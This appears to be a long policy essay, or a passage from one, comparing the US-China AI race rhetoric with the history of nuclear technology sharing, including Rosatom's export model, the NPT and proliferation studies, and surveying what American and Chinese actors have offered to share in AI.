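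Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on what they believe about these drawbacks and benefits. Rhetoric can change those beliefs. Warnings about losing control of AI make racing seem more dangerous. Putin's sentence, like other slogans about ruling the world, made winning seem more valuable, and it included no such warning.

Believing that the leader in AI will rule the world could also make the kind of war Musk had in mind more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI now, partly because superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most policymakers. A leader who took Putin's claim literally would not have that reason to hold back.

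### What race talk has done so far

The best-documented effect of calling AI a race is on regulation. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged people to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same argument in both American parties.

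The argument also affects decisions about safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, on military AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth was openly making the trade of safety for speed that Armstrong and colleagues put into their model.

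In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Trump answered that slowing American companies could give Beijing an advantage, according to Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power*. Amodei had helped to spread this argument in 2024, when he proposed that a group of allied countries should develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals.

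None of this measures how much less carefully companies build AI because of talk about China. Companies disliked regulation long before there was talk of an AI race, and American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. The talk may mostly give them a respectable reason for what they wanted to do anyway. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

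### The first Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for people who want to win a race, because its main rival was barely trying to build a bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and many of the physicists who worked on the American bomb were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. But Germany considered a crash programme and decided against it, according to *Are you really in a race?*, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war.

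An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944. It adds that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. If so, the United States raced to build a bomb when it had no rival, and in doing so helped the Soviet Union become one.

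The project, begun for fear of a German bomb, also continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists, had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues report that some of the scientists were still worried when the test came.

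In 1942 nobody in Washington could be sure what Germany was doing, and guessing wrong might have meant a nuclear-armed Hitler. The episode is a better reason to find out what a rival is doing than to assume it is doing nothing.

The comparison has a different problem as a guide to organising AI work. The Manhattan Project had one product, and everyone would know when it worked. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI is a long effort across a whole society with no such endpoint. That is right unless self-improving AI gives the leader a permanent lead, which would be an endpoint. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, much as the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people.

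### Is China running the same race?

China wants to lead in AI, but a country can do that without trying to build AGI first. Xi Jinping told officials in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric carried its own risks, but they acknowledged that it reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions.

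Chinese policy documents show little sign of a national sprint towards AGI. Transformer's survey of the evidence reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It focuses on using AI throughout industry, boosting the economy and coping with demographic change. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state AGI programme would need to do.

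Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Other Chinese companies have far less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

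Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further than he did with Cave. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the race between the United States and China for global dominance largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who profit from it. He says the real race to AGI is between companies that are mostly American. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Two of them had already doubted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race was under way, so this is not independent confirmation.

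Calling the whole competition a "fiction" goes too far, but the word fits the claim that both governments are sprinting towards AGI. However, the Chinese leadership debates in private, so outsiders have to infer its aims from what it publishes and does. And a country short of advanced chips would concentrate on using AI widely whether or not it wanted AGI. China's present strategy is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with more chips, or if an American company seemed close to building AGI.

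American rhetoric could change China's aims. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country sees the other's spending as a sign of hostile intent, so both speed up, and each takes the other's response as proof that the race was real. The claim that talk of a race is creating the race is a reasonable conjecture, but there is little direct evidence for it. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is only one remark, and export controls have probably alarmed Beijing more than any slogan.

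### If the rival races anyway

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for racing in *the free world must prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and thinks the survival of the free world depends on who gets it. According to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, many who agree with him also think China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, the United States would gain nothing by avoiding the word "race", and could end up under Chinese dominance if it slowed down alone.

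The two-team example shows when this reply works. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that commits itself to complete safety, but their rules let us calculate the result. If μ = 1, *e* = 1, and one team chooses *s* = 1 while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the risk of disaster barely falls, from 50 to 44 per cent. Aschenbrenner's fear is justified in this case.

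But if the other team knows about the commitment, it can be more careful too, and its best choice is *s* = 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to 12 per cent. Both teams do better than when both were racing, even though each still regards the other's victory as a catastrophe. This requires a commitment that the rival can see and believe, which is hard to arrange when the work happens in private data centres.

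The reply is therefore a good argument against slowing down alone and in secret, but a poor one for announcing that the winner will dominate the world, because a country can build data centres and guard its models without making that claim. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to keep a lead in AI, but they object to treating that lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to medicines and cars.

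A leader can also try to make its rivals less afraid of losing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side loses by breaking it. When the rewards for coming first are high, though, it works only if the gap between leader and follower falls within a certain range. Nuclear suppliers have offered a version of this exchange since the 1950s.

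## What does sharing nuclear technology mean in practice?

Russia shares nuclear technology mostly by selling it. Rosatom builds reactors abroad, supplies their fuel, trains their operators and often arranges a Russian loan. It does not sell weapon designs. It very rarely sells plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, because either would let the customer make its own fissile material. The main exception is China, which had already had nuclear weapons for decades when it bought Russian centrifuge enrichment plants in the 1990s.

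Rosatom earned $17.2 billion abroad in 2025, and its foreign orders grew to $206 billion, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2026). Those orders equal about 12 years of foreign revenue at the 2025 rate, but Russia itself provides some of the money. *The Geopolitics of Russia’s Civil Nuclear Exports Four Years into the War* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian loans cover 90 per cent of the $12.65 billion cost of the Rooppur plant in Bangladesh. If the Russian economy weakens, the government will probably lend less, and Rosatom's offer will become much less attractive, according to *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW.

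In August 2026, Rosatom's chief executive, Alexei Likhachev, said the company was building 28 reactors in nine countries, had agreements for 17 more and was talking to another 15 countries (Interfax, 2026). *Rosatom is building 28 reactors abroad and negotiating 50 more* (Aris, 2026) lists the nine as Bangladesh, Belarus, China, Egypt, Hungary, India, Iran, Turkey and Uzbekistan. In February, CSIS had counted at least 20 reactors under active construction in seven countries, while TASS gives 41 reactors in 11 countries. Likhachev's total includes small reactors, and the TASS figure probably includes projects not yet under construction.

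Rich countries buy from Russia too. In 2023 Russia earned $2.7 billion from enriched uranium, mostly from the United States and the European Union. Congress banned Russian uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027, because the United States could not replace Russian supplies at once, even though it invented industrial-scale enrichment.

### What Turkey gets at Akkuyu

Turkey licensed a site for a nuclear plant at Akkuyu, on its Mediterranean coast, in 1976, but failed for more than thirty years to get one built. In 2010 it signed an agreement with Russia for four reactors of 1,200 megawatts each. Akkuyu is the first nuclear plant in the world that a foreign supplier builds, owns and operates, according to TASS's *Rosatom focuses on launching Akkuyu NPP in 2026*.

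Turkey provides the land free of charge. Rosatom set up a company in Turkey, initially with only Russian shareholders, to finance and build the plant. The Russian side is also responsible for getting the permits, training Turkish staff, and running and maintaining the reactors, according to slides from a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2017 the Turkish regulator gave the company a licence to generate electricity for 49 years (Azernews, *Turkey grants 49-year electricity generation license to Akkuyu NPP Contractor*, 2017). Rosatom may sell shares to others but intends to keep at least 51 per cent, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE.

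Turkey pays for the plant by buying its electricity. For the first 15 years, a Turkish state company must buy 70 per cent of the output of the first two reactors and 30 per cent of the output of the other two, at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian plant for Turkey's Akkuyu*. If all four reactors run 90 per cent of the time, this will cost about $2.3 billion a year. Rosatom's company sells the rest on the open market and, after the 15 years, gives the Turkish state 20 per cent of its profits.

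Rosatom also supplies the fuel for the plant's whole life and manages its disposal, according to World Nuclear News' *Turkish consortium to buy into Akkuyu project*. Russia has an option to take the used fuel back for reprocessing, which would leave Turkey with none from which to extract plutonium.

Turkey should eventually get about a tenth of its electricity from Akkuyu without raising the construction money itself. It also gets engineers who know how to run a modern reactor, but it does not learn to enrich uranium and will not own the plant. The reactors are also late. The 2010 plan was to start them between 2016 and 2019, and the next target was October 2023. In September 2026 the energy minister expected the first reactor to start by the end of the year, according to Sputnik's *First Unit of Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant To Start Operating* (2026).

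Some of the delay came from countries that had not signed the agreement. CSIS reports that the American bank JP Morgan froze $2 billion meant for the plant, and that Germany took so long over an export permit for electrical parts from Siemens Energy that Rosatom bought Chinese ones instead. The United States later exempted the project from its financial sanctions. A country that imports its technology may therefore depend on the companies that supply its supplier, and on governments hostile to that supplier.

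But Russia depends on Turkey as well. Rosatom has spent billions on a plant it cannot move, and it needs Turkey to keep buying the electricity. In December 2025 Turkey's energy minister announced another $9 billion of Russian financing to finish the plant. Turkey is considering South Korea for its second nuclear site and China for its third.

Most of Rosatom's customers own their plants, which gives them more freedom. Changing fuel supplier is slow because manufacturers make fuel for a particular reactor design, but the Czech Republic and Hungary have signed contracts to buy Western fuel for their Russian-designed reactors.

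### The rules of nuclear trade

The United States began this kind of trade after secrecy had failed. By the end of 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs despite the McMahon Act. On 8 December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Congress changed the law the next year to allow civilian exports. The IAEA opened in 1957 but never became the store of material Eisenhower had described, because governments preferred to deal with each other directly. They sold or gave away reactors in return for a promise of peaceful use and, increasingly, the right to inspect.

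The NPT made these conditions general. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article I, they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those other members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It also forbids any member to export such material, or equipment specially designed for it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply.

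Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members promise to help one another do so through the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran has long argued that the article's right to develop nuclear energy includes enrichment, and the United States has disputed this. Even if the right does include enrichment, it does not oblige any particular seller to supply the technology. Russia, for example, can refuse to sell a centrifuge plant to Turkey without breaking the treaty.

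The main exporters use the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, to agree on what not to export. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Since 1992 its members have agreed to export reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, a condition the United States had adopted in 1978. They have made exceptions, most notably in 2008 for India, which has never joined the NPT.

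In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. The members could not agree, and Barack Obama's administration tried instead to get individual buyers of American technology to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). In 2011 the group agreed on a list of conditions for such sales. One is that suppliers should try to provide enrichment equipment in a form the buyer cannot copy. Under this arrangement, known as a "black box", the buyer operates the machines without learning how to make them.

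A country that relies on imported fuel may fear that its supplier will cut it off, which gives it a respectable reason to build its own enrichment plant. Fuel banks are meant to remove that reason. Russia set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia in 2010. The IAEA has had its own bank in Kazakhstan since 2019, with 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large reactor. The United States, the European Union and a charity to which the investor Warren Buffett had given $50 million were among the donors who paid for it. A country in good standing with inspectors can buy from the IAEA's bank at the market price if its normal supply fails and it can't find another. The bank could help a single country through a disruption, but it holds too little to make up for a major supplier that stopped exporting to everyone.

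Russia also lets other countries, such as Kazakhstan and Armenia, own part of an enrichment centre at Angarsk. They get a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium but no access to the centrifuge technology.

Such guarantees satisfy only a country whose real worry is fuel. Iran built enrichment plants despite having a foreign fuel supplier. Russia fuels Iran's reactor at Bushehr under an agreement to take the used fuel back, and is building two more reactors there, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom continuing work for Iran’s Bushehr units 2 and 3*.

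### When suppliers went further

The Soviet Union once shared much more than Rosatom does. In October 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that between 1958 and 1960 Soviet engineers trained Chinese technicians and supplied key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan. Moscow helped partly because it feared an American attack on China and wanted its ally to be able to deter one. But relations were getting worse. In June 1959 Moscow refused to send the sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it called its experts home.

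The Soviet Union withdrew its help after China had received much of the equipment and training, so it lost its influence over the programme without stopping it. China finished the work on its own and tested a bomb in October 1964, using uranium from Lanzhou.

India got the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion a peaceful one. It extracted the plutonium in a reprocessing plant it had built between 1958 and 1964, with training from the United States and chemical equipment bought openly there and in Europe. Few exporters worried about such sales at the time. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but India kept the reactor, the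 plant and the people who could run them.

Pakistan obtained its first centrifuge designs in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, brought them back to Pakistan. In the early 1980s, China gave Pakistan enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a bomb design. Khan and his associates supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Pakistan's government has blamed Khan alone, but Kroenig calls the transfers state-sponsored because senior officials, including heads of state, supported them. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, it handed over bomb drawings with notes in Chinese.

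The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped three more countries. Moscow had some control over the first decision and none over the others. A Rosatom customer could not start such a chain with what it receives, because that does not include enrichment technology.

### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Russia's ordinary exports of reactors and training may also spread nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they faced a military threat. It concluded that no nuclear assistance, including the training of scientists, is "proliferation-proof".

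His earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that each additional agreement raised a country's chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year by 11 per cent, and its chance of acquiring a bomb by 12 per cent. These are relative increases in a very small number. If a country's chance of starting a programme were 0.25 per cent, one more agreement would raise it to about 0.28 per cent, and eight more, the number Argentina gained between 1968 and 1978, would raise it to nearly 0.6 per cent. Having a long-standing rival made the chance almost ten times as high.

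A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign such agreements, so the desire for a bomb could lead to the agreements rather than the reverse. Fuhrmann tested this by estimating both effects together, and the agreements still seemed to have an effect. A more serious weakness is that he counted the agreements countries signed rather than the technology they received. By 2000 Luxembourg, which has never built a nuclear plant, had 63 agreements and India had 39.

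Kroenig looked only at the most sensitive help: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and assistance in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found 12 countries that had received it. Such help made a country about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons, after he allowed for wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries. But only three of the recipients in his data, China, Israel and Pakistan, acquired weapons, and the result is no longer statistically significant if any two of them are left out. North Korea, another recipient, tested its first bomb after his data ended. The other eight have not acquired one.

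The Soviet Union appears only once in Kroenig's list of suppliers, for helping China, while France appears five times. Since 1960, Moscow has been one of the more cautious exporters of the technologies that matter most for making a bomb. Kroenig also found that countries that received help building reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb, which is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's finding.

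The political scientist Nicholas Miller took this further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He compared countries that had a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor running or under construction, with countries that did not.

| Measure | With an energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
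| The same, counting only reactors already running | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Countries that sought the bomb and got it | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence reports that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of seeking the bomb in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The 0.51 per cent that makes nuclear energy look bad in the first comparison represents only about four countries. One of them was Iran, whose reactor project had stopped when its weapons programme began. The difference mostly disappears once Miller accounts for countries with reactors being richer and more industrial. The 0.17 per cent represents a single country, Argentina, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. With so few cases, Miller can't rule out a modest effect, but there is little sign of a large one in his data.

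He thinks that energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but also create political obstacles that roughly cancel this out. The first obstacle is that foreign intelligence agencies watch any country that has a reactor, so a government that wants to hide a weapons programme may do better without one. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it expected Iraq to start with a power reactor.

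Dependence on imports is the other obstacle. Sweden at first intended its energy programme to supply plutonium for weapons, but it came to rely on American heavy water and then wanted American fuel, and both came with conditions. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands about their nuclear programme in 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Fuel was only part of the pressure, because Taiwan also relied on the United States for its defence.

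Kroenig's and Miller's findings are consistent. Help with making fissile material is dangerous, while a reactor that runs on imported fuel adds little danger and gives the supplier some influence. Fuhrmann's result is harder to reconcile with theirs, but he counts agreements, which include both kinds of help and many deals that existed only on paper. The obstacles to proliferation that Miller describes also depend on suppliers being willing to use their influence. His figures come mostly from decades when the United States dominated the trade, and CNAS (2026) warns that the US ability to use civilian nuclear sales against proliferation is declining. Russia may be less willing to cut off a customer that it values as a partner against the West.

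### What an AI leader would be promising

A leader that shared AI as Russia shares nuclear technology would sell other countries the use of powerful systems, but not the ability to build them. It would set up data centres abroad, train local staff to run them, supply new models and often lend the money. It would not explain how to train a frontier model, just as Rosatom does not explain how to build a centrifuge. Putin's "know-how" would then mean knowing how to operate an AI system, which is much less than the word suggests. Russia's recent offer to give its Eurasian partners its training methods goes further and is closer to what the Soviet Union did for China.

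An AI leader that followed nuclear practice would commit to decades of supply, which is more than AI companies usually offer, and might place a reserve under neutral control. Rosatom has agreed to fuel Akkuyu for as long as the plant runs, and it cannot withdraw without losing its investment. Anthropic's foreign customers had no comparable guarantee when it switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Other governments can still interrupt a long contract, however, as the freezing of Akkuyu's money shows.

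In return, the leader would require customers to promise not to use what they received for weapons, and to let inspectors check. Those that refused, or that the leader distrusted, would get nothing.

Putin said in 2017 that nobody should monopolise AI, and that if Russia led in AI, it would share the technology as it shares nuclear technology. Nuclear sharing has spread the use of reactors to more than thirty countries, but far fewer can enrich uranium, and the suppliers have worked for fifty years to keep that number small. An AI leader could keep Putin's promise by letting other countries use its models, yet remain the only country able to build the most advanced ones.

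## What have governments and companies offered to share in AI?

Nuclear exporters sell reactors but withhold the means of making fissile material. AI suppliers have more choices, because they can sell a model as a service or hand it over as a file, and some give away things that no nuclear exporter would. One simple way to compare their offers is by what the recipient could still do if the supplier stopped helping.

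The United States mostly offers things it can withdraw. China's government offers training and cooperation, while Chinese companies give away complete models. Neither government has offered to teach other countries how to train a frontier model.

### From money to know-how

The table starts with the form of sharing that gives the receiver the least ability of its own.

| Form of sharing | What the receiver keeps if the giver stops | Can the giver withdraw it? | Can the giver stop misuse? | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
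|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or other benefits | Whatever it has already received | Only future payments | There is little to misuse | Turkey's share of Akkuyu's profits |
| Access over the internet | Nothing | Yes, within hours | Often, by refusing requests and closing accounts | Electricity from a reactor abroad |
| A data centre that the supplier builds and runs | A building full of chips, which it may be unable to operate | Yes, but the supplier loses its investment | Often, while its own staff are in charge | A foreign-run reactor |
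| Chips | Several years of computing | Only repairs, updates and new deliveries | Hardly, after the sale | An enrichment plant that the buyer cannot copy |
| Open weights | The model, permanently | No | No | Fuel that never runs out |
| Training methods and data | The ability to make new models, if it has the chips | No | No | Centrifuge designs |

Money comes first, even though the giver cannot take it back, because a country can receive a cheque, or a cheap drug that somebody else's AI discovered, without learning anything about AI. A data centre on a country's own soil gives it only limited independence, because the supplier owns the models and employs most of the skilled staff. But the supplier cannot move the building, so the host gains some bargaining power, as Turkey has with Rosatom.

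Owning the chips makes a much bigger difference, because the owner can train or run whatever it likes on them and no supplier reads its requests. Chips therefore resemble a "black box" enrichment plant more than fuel. The seller keeps some influence because chips wear out and go out of date.

Open weights have no good nuclear counterpart. A reactor uses up its fuel, but a country can copy a model as often as it likes. The publisher's safeguards are in the same file as the model, and a user with modest skill can remove them with further training. Whether open weights give a country more independence than chips depends on which it lacks. A country with chips can download a model in an afternoon, but a country with only the model must rent chips, possibly from the supplier it was trying to avoid.

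Russia's offer to share training methods with its Eurasian partners belongs at the bottom of the table. Chinese companies also publish papers that explain many of their methods, but they usually don't release the data.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides sharing more simply, into resources (such as compute), access to AI systems, and the money that AI earns. Under either classification, the safest forms of sharing leave the receiver most dependent, while the forms that make it independent also let it do harm. Nuclear exporters have faced the same tradeoff since the 1950s and have mostly chosen to keep receivers dependent.

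### The American menu

On 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Donald Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot." He added that a leader does not open its technology to others, according to CBS News. Seven weeks later, his government presented a list of American AI systems for other countries to buy.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI packages it will promote through the American SI Exports Program (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" means fake. Each package must cover hardware, data, models, security and applications. American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as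 a "menu", and the companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. On 30 November the department opened a second route for groups that want to supply only part of a system for a particular deal.

The companies submitted 78 applications, and 19 of them lead the 33 groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A place on the list is not a contract, so the programme has shared very little so far.

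A sale could give the buyer anything from access over the internet to the chips themselves, depending on who owns and runs the hardware. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's cloud on American infrastructure, so a foreign ministry that bought it would get only access, which Salesforce or the US government could end.

The executive order behind the programme openly aims to have American AI adopted worldwide and to "secure our continued technological dominance" (quoted by CyberScoop). Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, doubt that the programme will achieve much unless the administration stops using it to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right, the value of the contracts will be a poor measure of success, and it would be better to count the buyers who would otherwise have chosen a Chinese system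 or none.

Washington was also tightening its control over chips. The November rule against remote use of chips by Chinese companies also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. But the United States had relaxed its limits on chips for the United Arab Emirates after the country supported the American side in the conflict with Iran, according to a July headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had recommended something similar: using chips as leverage in deals with countries that might lean towards either Washington or Beijing.

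Trump can therefore refuse to "open it up" and still run his export programme. The programme resembles Rosatom's business, though Trump calls such trade selling and Putin called it sharing.

### China's organisation and China's companies

China's most visible offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By August it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). India had not joined. No G7 or European Union country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

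Setting up the organisation is taking time. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify and the organisation now had 38 founding members. Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, the day Putin revised his claim about ruling the world, according to the Russian site Klerk.ru.

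A council of members makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO has three priorities: building members' skills through training and joint research, matching countries that want AI with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese standards, which seems likely if most of the suppliers are Chinese. None of these priorities commits China to providing chips, weights or training methods. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, an Iranian official at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing, called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, which is much more than WAICO has promised.

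Xi's own offers have been modest. In July he said that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation instead of one country's "solo", and announced 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). There are more than a hundred such countries, so each would get fewer than 50 places on average.

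On 19 November Xi spoke to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (Xi, 2026), the text of his speech, calls for "an open ecosystem for innovation" and the broad use of AI. He promised $20 million for cooperation within APEC, about $1 million for each of the other 20 economies, and AI is only one of the things it may pay for. Dawn reported that a year earlier he had used the same forum to promote WAICO and to say that it could make AI a "public good for the international community". This time he did not mention WAICO.

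China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico shortly before the summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. Trump told the APEC leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

Chinese companies have shared far more than the Chinese state. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Singapore's national model and the Emirati model K2-Think both build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. A country that starts from Qwen can adapt it to its own language and laws, and neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch it off. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates got Qwen, the most useful thing China has shared, without joining China's organisation, WAICO; neither was a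 member in August. However, they got no promise that China would share more.

### What became of OpenAI's promise

Several companies promised to share AI before they had developed much of it. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, wrote privately to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that the laboratory did not have to share the science. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk, one of the recipients.

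OpenAI largely followed the course Sutskever had predicted. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only over the internet. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 it returned to open weights with two models weaker than its best.

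OpenAI had also promised to share money. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps was to go to the non-profit. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent. That stake was worth roughly $130 billion, but the caps were meant for a future in which AI made the company extremely rich. In that future, the non-profit would have received nearly all of the additional wealth under the old rules, and would receive only about a quarter under the new ones.

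Meta has made a similar shift more recently. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Much like Roosevelt's promise to Britain, these companies' promises required little sacrifice at first but a great deal once their models became valuable.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues tried to design a promise that would last. A company would sign a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if those profits ever passed a large fraction of world output, such as 1 per cent, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. It should be willing to sign early, because it would probably never have to pay. If it promised a fifth of its profits above $1 trillion and then made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $200 billion, or about $25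 for every person alive.

A contract is harder to abandon than a slogan, but a company that rich would have excellent lawyers and perhaps a government's support. The clause also shares only money, so a payment of $25 per person would make a country slightly richer without reducing its dependence.

### Claude Mythos and its chosen users

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and shared it with organisations it chose. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected that others would soon have similar abilities, perhaps including people who would not use them safely, so it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start.

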